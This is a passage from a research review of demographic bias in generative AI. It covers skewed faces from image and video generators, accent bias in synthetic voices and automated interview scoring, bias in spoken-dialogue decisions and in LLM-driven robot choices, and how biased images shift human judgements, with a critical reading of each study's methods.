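
The experiment doesn't show whether either kind of unequal cooperation occurs, because the models only chose between avatars and never had to act on the advice. Researchers could test this by giving a model one avatar at a time and counting how often it follows the same spoken suggestion.

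## Bias in generated faces, voices and gestures

An image generator may create the avatar that a player or job applicant meets, and other models may produce its voice and movements. If a developer asks for "a friendly interviewer" without specifying gender or race, a realistic face will still suggest both to viewers, so the generator fills them in from associations it learned in training. If most training pictures captioned "interviewer" showed White women, most of the interviewers it generates will probably be White women too.

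Image generators produce a narrow range of people even from the plainest descriptions. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested four such descriptions in January 2026 on two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generator made 400 pictures from each description, with the word "photorealistic" added. DeepFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a face, labelled the pictures.

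| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, men |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 71% of the people in GPT's pictures were men, while 94% of those in Gemini's were women. Pooling the two sets gives 61.5% women, which looks like a mild bias but hides the fact that the models skew in opposite directions. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in each set White, and none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's pictures Black or Asian.

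Most users would treat the four descriptions as synonyms, but using "someone" changed GPT's output from mostly male to mostly female. Balestri suggests that the model learned to associate the word with women during training. A program that rewrites prompts before they reach the generator could also have caused the change, and outsiders can't tell which did. An audit that uses a single wording may therefore be wrong about other wordings, even about the direction of the bias.

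### Amplification depends on the baseline

Researchers often report that generators amplify bias, meaning that the output is more skewed than some baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much depends on the baseline. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, and calculated

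A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive A means the output is further from an equal split than the training data. For engineers, G was 10. The table applies the formula to three baselines. The workforce figure is a US government statistic used in a later audit, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026).

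| Baseline for engineers | Women | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points |
| Only those whose captions don't mention gender | 10% | 0 points |
| Engineers working in the United States, 2023 | 16% | 6 points |

Depending on the baseline, the same pictures exaggerate the imbalance by 15 points, by 6 or not at all. The two training baselines differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Gender appeared in the captions of 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Many women are therefore labelled "female mechanic" in the data, while "mechanic" alone goes mostly with men. A tester's prompt leaves gender out, so it resembles the captions that use "mechanic" alone.

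Across all occupations, average amplification was 12.6 points. It fell to 4.4 when Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that omitted gender and closely resembled the prompts. It fell to 0.7 when they used the training captions as prompts, or 2.1 for captions that don't state a gender. These averages exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the output. Girrbach and colleagues found many such reversals, though they too compared bare prompts with captions of every kind.

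The same mismatch weakens a comparison by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They generated 10,000 pictures of "a person" with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and 65% showed men. Women and men were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from the training collection, so the researchers concluded that the generator adds bias of its own. But they had selected training pictures whose captions contained words such as "woman", "man" or "person". Many of the women in the sample probably had captions containing "woman", a word that wasn't in the prompt. White people made up 47% of the generated pictures and 63% of the sample, so the generator was less skewed than the sample on race.

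To tell whether a skew comes from the generator or its training data, a developer needs to compare the generated images with training images whose captions match the prompts. A company that wants its pictures to reflect the makeup of a profession needs to compare them with that profession's workforce. Whatever causes the skew, a viewer who sees one woman among ten engineers gets the same impression.

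### From early Stable Diffusion to current generators

The first large audits examined early versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues reported that version 1.4 linked attractiveness with White people and "thug" with Black people, and Ghosh and Caliskan found that most of version 2.1's pictures of "a person" showed light-skinned Western men. AlDahoul and colleagues then made 10,000 pictures with SDXL for each of 32 professions. Men outnumbered women in 20 of the 25 professions in their main analysis. Most cleaners and security guards were Black, and none of the pictures of "a terrorist" showed a White person.

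Gupta and Brown put four versions through the same test, with 20 occupations, five wordings and 100 pictures per occupation from each version.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Men | Shortfall of women against the US workforce | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

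Averaged over these 20 occupations, women make up about half the US workforce, so their overall shortfall is nearly the same whether the standard of fairness is an equal split or a match with the actual workforce.

Most of the improvement in version 3 Medium came in jobs that women mainly hold. In those ten jobs, the share of men fell from 66% in SDXL to 45%. Earlier versions had often shown mostly men in such jobs. For example, women hold 82% of US social work jobs, but only 22% of the social workers in version 2.1's pictures were women. Scientists remained at least 82% male in every version, although 48% of US scientists are women. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, similarly found that generated portraits of people in science and technology showed almost only White men, who tended to be older.

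The share of men among generated pilots moved in the opposite direction, rising from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98% in the newest. Compared with the US workforce, where 9% of pilots are women, the earlier versions showed slightly too many women and the newest shows too few. The share of White people also rose with each version. DeepFace assigned all the labels, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of them, agreeing with 48. That check is enough to trust the overall male majority, but small differences between versions are less certain.

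The same researchers found fewer men in pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 (roughly 68%) than in those from Stable Diffusion (84.5%). But they had picked the five occupations where Stable Diffusion was most skewed, so almost any other generator would have looked better.

A smaller racial gap between occupations can also give a false impression of progress. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew different races for well-paid and badly paid roles, while the newer Flux-1 showed little difference and drew mostly White people for both.

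*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested fast, cheap versions of three newer generators: Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Each prompt named one of 50 occupations, 50 places or 50 surnames, and each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the people by apparent race, and the researchers compared the results with US census figures using total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.31 for Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the people pictured would need to belong to a different group for the pictures to match the census.

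Generators with similar scores can make different errors. Imagen overrepresented White people by 20% in the occupation prompts, and Flux did so to a lesser degree. The classifier labelled only 172 people Black in Imagen's 15,000 pictures. Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Chen, Kim and Schmidt, produced accurate results in all three generators, but surnames common among Black Americans, such as Charles, produced pictures of too few Black people.

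By US standards, Stable Diffusion showed too few White people and, in occupations such as chief executive, too many Asian people. The occupation prompts don't mention a country, though, and Mucher and colleagues note that these pictures come closer to the makeup of the world's population. The figures for Hispanic people are the least reliable, because the classifier and two human raters often disagreed about who looked Hispanic and who looked White.

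Gender and racial associations in generated videos of occupations also track the makeup of the workforce. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's Sora to make 30 five-second videos for each of 17 occupations. They averaged CLIP's vectors for 20 frames of each video and measured whether the average was closer to videos of men or women, and of White or Black Americans. An occupation's association with men correlated at 0.93 with men's share of its workers, and its association with White people correlated at 0.83 with White people's share.

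Such correlations show that Sora ranks occupations much as the workforce does, but they don't measure whether it shows enough women or Black people overall. Even the five occupations the researchers chose for their association with Black people leaned towards White people on average. The measure can also understate a bias. For doctors, engineers and software developers, human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, yet the score showed only a small or medium leaning, apparently because work clothes also affect CLIP's scores.

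Attempts to correct a skew can overshoot. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and that one set of its images of data scientists showed only women. They noticed that OpenAI's system had altered their prompts, which may explain the result. Meta's Emu was more balanced.

When Sun and colleagues added an instruction against bias to their Sora prompts, the videos shifted towards women and Black people regardless of the original balance. This brought occupations associated with men closer to gender balance, but it worsened the imbalance for nurses and primary school teachers, who were already shown more often as women. Janitors and postal workers, who had been shown slightly more often as White, were now shown more often as Black.

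Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected human ratings of bias in pictures from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1, and found that established bias scores only partly matched those ratings.

### When members of a group all look alike

Homogenisation is a fault in which a generator draws the members of one group as more alike than the members of another. Suppose a company orders 60 avatars, ten from each of six racial groups. The groups are equal in size, but the ten Middle Eastern men all have the same beard and robe, while the ten White men look no more alike than strangers. Generating more pictures of Middle Eastern men doesn't help, because they repeat the same face.

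AlDahoul and colleagues measured how alike SDXL's faces were within each racial group, using 1,000 pictures per group. They used a neural network to turn each face into a vector, then calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to the others in its group. The faces of Middle Eastern people were the most alike, with a mean of 0.61, and those of White people were the least alike. In a small sample the researchers inspected by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and brown skin, and the women appeared to wear traditional dress.

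The network used to measure similarity may have inflated the score for Middle Eastern faces. If it was trained on few such faces, it may rate them as similar even when they differ. But when the researchers retrained the generator on varied real portraits, the score fell to 0.41 on the same measure, so at least part of the similarity came from the generator.

Newer generators have the same fault. Mucher and colleagues subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within each group. In all three generators, Black people resembled one another more than members of other groups did. In Flux, which otherwise drew the most varied faces, the difference for Black people's faces was 0.110. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest range of skin tones but the most similar faces overall, so a test of skin tone alone would have ranked it first for diversity.

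Among the faces Imagen generated, those with the darkest skin had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those with medium skin. Only 40 of its pictures fell into the darkest range, and if many came from the same few prompts, that alone could make them look alike.

Newer versions of an image model don't necessarily produce more varied images. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) covers 93 stigmatised identities and reports about 30% less variation in skin tone in SDXL than in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Skin tone varied least in images of racial and ethnic groups.

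Even when generated images show equal numbers of women and men, their expressions and poses can differ. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an earlier study of more than 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2. In pictures of occupations dominated by women, women were smiling or had their heads tilted down more often than men.

### Facial movements generated from speech

An avatar that talks must also move its eyes, head and face, and a model can generate these movements from the speech. *Mitigation of gender bias in automatic facial non-verbal behaviors generation* (Delbosc, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model, FaceGen, and examines whether the movements it generates differ for women and men. For every four seconds of speech, FaceGen produces 100 frames of movement, each with 28 numbers that describe the gaze, the position of the head and the strength of 17 facial movements, such as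 raising an eyebrow. The researchers trained FaceGen to match the real speaker's movements and to produce movements that a second network, trained to distinguish real movements from generated ones, would classify as real.

FaceGen gets no information about the speaker's gender except what the speech carries. To test whether gender still shows in the movements, the researchers trained a separate classifier to guess it from the movements alone. The classifier was right for 90% of the real segments in the test recordings and 81% of the segments FaceGen generated from the same speech. An avatar with a woman's voice may therefore move in a typically female way even though nobody asked for that.

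The evidence is thin, because the classifier was trained on two men and two women and tested on only one other man and one other woman. If it had learned personal habits unrelated to gender, it would still have had a one-in-four chance of classifying both test speakers correctly. All the speakers were French actors playing scenes about everyday sexism and racism, so some of the differences may come from the roles they played.

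It is also unclear whether FaceGen weakens or strengthens the difference. The classifier's lower accuracy suggests that gender is harder to detect in the generated movements, but the distance between the man's and the woman's movements, adjusted for differences in speed, rose from 31.6 in the recordings to 32.4 in the output. Delbosc and colleagues treat this rise as evidence that generative models can amplify bias, although an increase of under 3% between two people is too small to establish that.

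They count any detectable gender difference as bias, even if nobody finds it demeaning. A stricter case for harm would need to show which movements differ, for example whether avatars with female voices smile or look away more often, and how users respond. The overall accuracy figures don't show either of these.

FaceGen covers only the face and head. The researchers set the movements to zero whenever a person in the recordings was silent, so the model can't show how an avatar listens. The closest evidence on listening comes from Bilalpur and colleagues' smile generator, which takes the speaker's sex as an input. Neither experiment measured hand gestures. A test of listening could play the same words to an avatar in many women's and men's voices and compare how often it nods, smiles and looks at the speaker.

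### Accents in synthetic voices

Companies that sell synthetic voices decide which accents to include. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, studied two popular services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, whose ready-made English voices covered five accents in 2024: African, American, Australian, British and Indian. The "African" label stood for a whole continent, but ElevenLabs had only Nigerian voices under it and Speechify had only Kenyan, Nigerian and Tanzanian ones, so neither offered a Ghanaian voice. Speechify had just one high-pitched Indian voice.

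Michel and colleagues generated 58 voices, with high and low pitch in each accent, and asked 250 people to rate how natural and how easy to understand the voices were. Another 250 people compared recordings of real speakers with voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice, without knowing which was which. The researchers also interviewed 26 people after playing them clones of their own voices. Michel and colleagues report differences in quality between the accents and conclude that synthetic voice services may reinforce the advantage of people who have a prestigious accent.

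Each participant in the two surveys rated only voices with their own accent. They were well placed to notice a poor imitation, but this design makes it harder to compare accents. If Australians are stricter raters than Indians, Australian voices will score lower even when they are equally good. *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) collected 19,600 ratings of synthetic speech in ten English accents and found a bias when listener and speaker shared an accent. One remedy would be to have every group rate every accent and adjust for how strict each group is.

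A voice clone can also lose part of the speaker's accent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with a heavy regional accent, using ElevenLabs and two other systems. The 67 listeners thought the clones sounded less like the original speakers when those speakers had an accent. They also found clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the gain was larger for accented speech. The systems may have shifted accented voices towards the standard, which would explain both results, but the two groups' recordings came from different collections, which may have influenced the ratings.

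Some speakers might welcome such a change in a business presentation but not in a message to their family. The study doesn't show how the change sounds to people at home, because the researchers excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region. Huang and colleagues found that ratings of how closely a synthetic voice resembles the speaker are tightly linked to ratings of how closely it matches the accent, which suggests that a clone that loses the accent also sounds less like the speaker.

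Automatic checks may miss this loss. Yang and colleagues also compared the recordings using five speaker-recognition networks. After allowing for how much each person's voice varies between recordings, they found no reliable difference in the networks' results between accented and standard speakers. A company that relies on such a network could therefore conclude that it clones everyone equally well, even though listeners hear a difference.

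## Automated interviewers and social robots

Some companies use AI to transcribe job applicants' interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). If the score decides who advances, a difference in treatment too small to notice in a chatbot's reply can keep an applicant from getting the job.

Suppose two groups of applicants give equally good answers and the scores in each group form a bell curve, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the cut-off lets through half of the favoured group, 38% of the other group will pass. If it lets through only the top 10% of the favoured group, 5.7% of the other group will pass. The same bias in the scores therefore creates a larger relative gap in pass rates when an employer is more selective.

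### Scoring the same words in different accents

*The Cost of Sounding Different* (Ahia et al., 2026) tested whether accent affects the scores that AI models give to spoken answers. Four models rated answers in five accents from 1 to 7, for delivery and for content, and the researchers ran a check with 52 human speakers. The same words received lower scores in Chinese and Nigerian accents. The models transcribed those accents well, so misheard words are unlikely to explain the lower scores.

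An employer could argue that delivery matters for a job on the telephone, although how clear an accent sounds depends on the listener. A caller from Lagos, for example, may find a Nigerian accent the clearest of the five. The importance of delivery would not justify a content score that changes with accent, because by Billa's measure the sound should add almost nothing to the transcript.

Lin and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result in *VIBE*. In one task, the model acts as a senior human resources manager who assesses a candidate's competence, interaction style and cultural fit, and recommends a pay level. On the study's scale from 0 to 100, the average difference between accents was 2.3, and only one of the 12 models, DeSTA, showed a statistically significant difference, at 9.5. In a second set of recordings, in which 24 speakers read the same 400 sentences, the average was 2.0.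 Seven models showed a significant difference, but none scored above 5.1. The average difference between genders was 1.9.

The two studies can both be right, because *VIBE* could easily miss a penalty for foreign accents. Both of its accent collections contain only second-language speakers of English. If a model marked all these speakers down by one point, their ratings would still match and *VIBE*'s score would be zero. The collections also include no Nigerian accents.

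*VIBE* also counts words and phrases extracted from the assessment, whereas Ahia and colleagues used numerical ratings. Counting words can miss small differences, because a candidate whose rating falls from 6 to 5.5 out of 7 may still be called "competent" in the written review. Numerical ratings can also be too coarse. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that their AI judge's ratings of advice clustered at 3 out of 5, which made small differences between accents hard to detect.

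Four of *VIBE*'s 12 models scored exactly 0.00 for accent in the larger collection. With 406 speakers, even an unbiased model would show small differences by chance, so these models probably gave everyone the same assessment once the researchers had dropped rare answers. The models had little to assess, because every speaker read the same paragraph instead of answering an interview question. A model that gives all these speakers the same assessment might still rank real applicants by accent.

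People also judge applicants by their accents. *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, describes an experiment in which 153 listeners rated the employability of 30 voices on a five-point scale. They rated women with Anglo accents highest and women with non-Anglo accents lowest. An audit of an automated interviewer therefore needs to report results for each combination of gender and accent.

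### Yes-or-no decisions

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined decisions instead of scores. The researchers used GPT-4o to write short requests about job applications, awards and the assignment of tasks. A job applicant, for example, names a position, describes relevant experience and a weakness or two, and asks for a decision. Software read the requests aloud in voices that differed in age, gender or accent, and the researchers gave the recordings to four models.

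Their group unfairness score compares the decisions for one group, a, with those for every other group, s, on the same requests:

Γ(a) = [1 / (N(G − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{s≠a} |Pᵢ(yes | a) − Pᵢ(yes | s)|

Here N is the number of requests, G is the number of groups, and Pᵢ(yes | a) is the probability of a favourable decision on request i when a voice from group a makes the request. The researchers report the highest score among the groups. The table gives the results for job interviews.

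| Model | Age | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

If a model gives a plain yes or no each time, a gender score of 0.205 means that it decided differently on the man's and the woman's versions of a request about one time in five. This doesn't mean that women did worse, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. A model that favours men in ten cases and women in ten others gets the same score as one that favours men in all twenty.

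Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with gender. A borderline applicant could also receive different decisions with two different men's voices, and comparing such pairs would show how much of the 0.205 is ordinary inconsistency. That inconsistency would also be a problem for applicants, but it would need a different remedy from bias against a group.

The lower scores for accent are encouraging, but the accents were made with a different program from the voices for age and gender, so the software could explain part of the gap. The "African" accent also represents a whole continent, as it did in the commercial voice libraries.

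Wu and colleagues next took cases in which the models had rejected every group and argued against the decision for up to four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni changed its decision for 88% of older men, 71% of younger men and 69% of younger women. For GLM-4-Voice, the figures were 95%, 91% and 84%. An audit that recorded only the first decision would have found no difference in these cases. The comparison omits older women and has no margins of error. Qwen2.5-Omni's two-point gap between younger men and younger women may therefore be due to chance, but its gap between older men and both younger groups is much larger.

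The results for recommendations are harder to interpret. The models suggested courses, entertainment and careers, and the researchers compared the ranked lists for different groups. Their main measure is the highest agreement between any two groups' lists minus the lowest. With lists of ten items, the formula as printed can't give a value above 0.41, but the reported values reach 0.81, so the formula is probably missing a factor.

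The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which model did worse. The table gives averages of 0.64 to 0.71 for Gemini and 0.47 to 0.52 for GPT-4o Audio, while the text gives almost the same ranges with the models swapped. Wu and colleagues conclude that recommendations tend to amplify differences between groups. But their measures for decisions and recommendations have different units, so a recommendation score of 0.6 isn't necessarily worse than a decision score of 0.2.

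An employer's instructions can also cause a model to discriminate. In one test, *The Model Hears You* (2025) combined a prompt containing a salary guideline that discriminated by gender with a sentence, spoken in 43 synthetic voices, about looking for a job as a software engineer. GPT-4o showed a large bias. The spoken sentence didn't mention gender, so the model must have inferred it from the voice. A spoken interview therefore removes the protection that applicants get from leaving the gender box blank on a form.

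In two other tests, the same model had no discriminatory guideline. Its bias was weaker when it advised people on whether to apply for work as a carpenter or a housekeeper, and very faint when it judged whether a student's presentation sounded confident. The hiring test therefore shows that the model could apply a discriminatory rule using a speaker's voice, but not that it would underpay women without such a rule.

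### The same recording with a different face

In a video interview, the applicant's face could affect how a model rates her speech. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 960 synthetic recordings in standard American English and standard Seoul Korean. Each lasts 20 to 30 seconds and contains the kind of remark a lawyer, doctor or hotel employee might make at work. Nine models rated each recording on its own and then with portraits of Korean, White and Black people of the same gender as the speaker. The generated portraits all have the same grey polo shirt, framing and plain background.

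One task was to rate how native the speaker sounded on a four-point scale: 1 (heavy accent), 2 (noticeable accent), 3 (near-native) or 4 (native standard). The table shows how much the average rating changed when the researchers added a portrait.

| Model | English, Korean face | English, White face | English, Black face | Korean, Korean face | Korean, White face | Korean, Black face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
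| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.26 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.21 | −0.14 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| InteractiveOmni | +0.48 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.29 |
| MiniCPM | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.01 |

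Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop of 0.87 is equivalent to moving 87% of the recordings from "native" to "near-native" because of a Korean face. Gemini 3 Flash rated the English recordings higher with a White or Black face than with the sound alone, and lower with a Korean face. Since no rating can exceed 4 ("native"), it must have rated some of these recordings below native when it received only the sound.

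Kim and colleagues describe the effect as specific to English, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of Korean speech hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit that description less well, because it rated Korean speech 0.27 lower when the face was White, almost as large a drop as for English speech when the face was Korean. This model seems to associate each language with certain faces.

The remaining three models, OmniVinci and two versions of Gemma 3n, gave exactly the same average rating with every face. They may have given every recording the same rating, in which case the test couldn't have detected a bias in them.

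A lower rating for nativeness didn't necessarily come with a lower rating for ability. The models also rated speakers' expertise in law and finance, technology and medicine from 0 to 100. For English speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this rating by 5.3 points with a Korean face, 4.7 with a White face and 7.4 with a Black face. A company that ranks applicants by expertise therefore might not disadvantage Asian applicants, but one that requires native-level English could reject them because of their faces.

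The researchers argue that models reward White and Black speakers for unexpected fluency in Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only partly support this. Its expertise ratings in Korean rose less for White faces (5.9 points) than for Korean ones (6.2). They rose most for Black faces (7.6), but this was also true in English, where a Black speaker's fluency should not be unexpected.

The widest gap was in ratings of warmth and sincerity for service and care jobs. With English speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating rose by 3.4 points for Korean faces and fell by 12.7 points for White faces. But the study used only four portraits from each racial group, two of women and two of men, so one or two less friendly-looking White faces could explain the gap.

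A still portrait is also a poor substitute for a person on a video call. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) made lip-synced videos in which different faces appear to speak the same audio, to measure changes in transcription accuracy. Researchers could use similar videos to test interview scores more realistically.

Appearance can also affect a choice between people with equal qualifications. In *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to choose between two equally qualified students, for instance for a recommendation. They measured bias as the distance from an even split, so 0 means neither side had an advantage and 0.5 means the same side always won. When they compared text-only descriptions with images using GPT-4o, the distance for race was 0.009 with text and 0.187 with images, the latter equivalent to choosing one side about 69% of the time. For family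 income and status, the distance rose from 0.063 to 0.154.

These figures don't show which group benefited. In the main test, most models favoured students in good health and students from poorer backgrounds. Some of the pictures' effect may come from details missing from the written descriptions, since a generated picture of a poor student can include worn clothes or a shabby room.

Li and colleagues also found that models with little bias in a word-association test could still make biased choices between students, so developers have to test the models' decisions directly. The researchers warn that when most models share a preference, the same people may lose out wherever they apply. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced interviewer may find a fairer one at another company, but this is less likely if both companies use models with the same bias.

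### How a robot chooses an action

A social robot must decide how close to stand to someone, which expression to show and whom to help. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how two language models make such choices. The study appeared first as a preprint and later in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* (Lindahl, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025).

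The researchers followed SayCan, an established method for controlling robots with a language model. A prompt i describes the situation, and each possible action has a written label l. The robot chooses the label that the model considers the most probable continuation of the prompt:

l* = argmax p(l | i)

The distance labels are "close", "moderate" and "far". The researchers changed only the description of the person in the prompt, using terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. When the robot had to choose between two people, such as whom to ask to cook dinner or do the laundry, the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the pair.

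The table lists people for whom each model chose an unfavourable option. The researchers chose the terms and included some offensive ones, such as "gypsy" and "mute", to see how the models would respond.

| Choice | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Show sadness | Palestinian, blind, mute, paralysed, amputee | Paralysed, old, elderly |
| Show disgust | – | Iraqi, Christian, Muslim, Jewish |
| Show fear | – | Arab |
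| Assume the person wants the robot far away | Autistic | Atheist, Jewish |
| Expect a dirty office | Gypsy, ADHD, child, teenager, young | Black |
| Low rescue priority (examples) | White, atheist, able-bodied | White, American, Kenyan, able-bodied |

The researchers note that disabled people often experience displays of sadness or pity as demeaning. A robot that looks sad whenever a blind visitor arrives would cause representational harm even if it then gave her the right directions. A robot that keeps its distance from an autistic visitor could also make it harder for her to get help.

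Azeem and colleagues regard the rescue results as mostly positive, because disabled people and ethnic minorities are often more vulnerable in disasters. But the prompt contains no information about injuries or danger. A robot makes a poor decision if it gives an able-bodied man low priority without knowing whether he is bleeding, even if able-bodied men are often less vulnerable.

Always choosing the most probable label magnifies slight preferences, as it did when audio language models suggested hobbies. When rating trust in a human co-worker, Mistral gave "low" a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone. An even split between the three options would be 0.33 each, so the model had almost no preference. But "low" was narrowly the most probable label for Black, Nigerian and Vietnamese people, among others, so a robot that always chose the top label would distrust them. "Low" also came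 first for Americans, which suggests that some of these results are close to random.

GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave unfavourable options a probability near zero for most people but a very high one for a few. It gave a dirty office a probability of at least 0.8 when the occupant was a "gypsy", a child or someone with ADHD. "Romani", another word for the same ethnic group, didn't have this effect. How a robot treats a Romani man could therefore depend on which word another program used to describe him.

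Combining characteristics produced further differences in the models' predictions. GPT-3.5 predicted that a White man with ADHD would have a dirty office, but did not predict this for a Black man with ADHD. Mistral put the probability of a dirty office at about 0.2 for a White autistic man and 0.5 for a Black autistic man.

The table is a poor guide to what a current robot would do, because both models are several generations old and the results may depend on the exact wording of each prompt. The method remains a concern. A newer chatbot might decline to say how much it trusts a blind person, but it cannot refuse when a program compares only the probabilities of "low", "medium" and "high". Lindahl reports that in separate safety tests, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

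The researchers described each person's identity in words, so their experiment doesn't test robot vision. In practice, the description could come from a conversation, a stored record or a program that guesses identity from a camera picture, and each source can add errors. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that doesn't detect a child can't choose a safe distance from her, even if its language model is fair.

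In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) used pictures of people to test an existing robot control program that relied on CLIP to match commands with images. According to Azeem and colleagues, the program identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races, and chose women less often than men when the command mentioned a "doctor". It also acted on commands that mentioned a "criminal", although a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime.

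## What biased output does to the people who see it

Generated pictures appear in advertisements, presentations and news stories, so people can see a generator's biased output without using the generator. If that output changes what they believe, it could also affect how they treat others, for instance in hiring. Stereotyped pictures shifted people's judgements within a single session in some experiments but had no measurable effect in others.

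### Choosing who looks like a financial manager

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether pictures from Stable Diffusion change people's ideas about who does a certain job. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then ran a three-stage experiment with 100 people.

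In the first stage, participants saw photographs of six real people at a time: a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). They did this 100 times, each time clicking on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. In the second stage, some participants saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the others saw abstract fractal patterns. The third stage repeated the first. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each kind of person.

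| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After generated managers | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

After seeing the AI-generated pictures of managers, people chose White men 5.8 percentage points more often than before, mainly instead of Asian women. People who saw fractals chose White men 1.1 points less often. These changes differ by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13, so the pictures probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. Glickman and Sharot replicated the effect in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task.

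The researchers acknowledge that the task has no definitive right answer, so the experiment can show that judgements shifted but not how far the new ones are from the truth. The participants also knew that the pictures showed financial managers and came from an AI. Some may have treated the pictures as information about the job, and others may have guessed what the researchers expected.

The comparison with the group that saw fractals rules out practice and tiredness as explanations for the change in people's choices. It doesn't show that the skew in the pictures caused the change, because seeing any pictures of financial managers might have had the same effect. A third group that saw equal numbers of all six kinds of people as financial managers would have tested this.

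### Associating men with brilliance

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, looked for changes in implicit bias, an automatic association that a person may not notice or agree with. Across three studies with a total of 1,881 people in the United States, most participants tried what they believed was a prototype image generator. They picked prompts such as "physicist" or "nurse" from a list and saw four pictures for each. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many showed women. Half of the 12 occupations were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. A comparison group saw only objects and animals.

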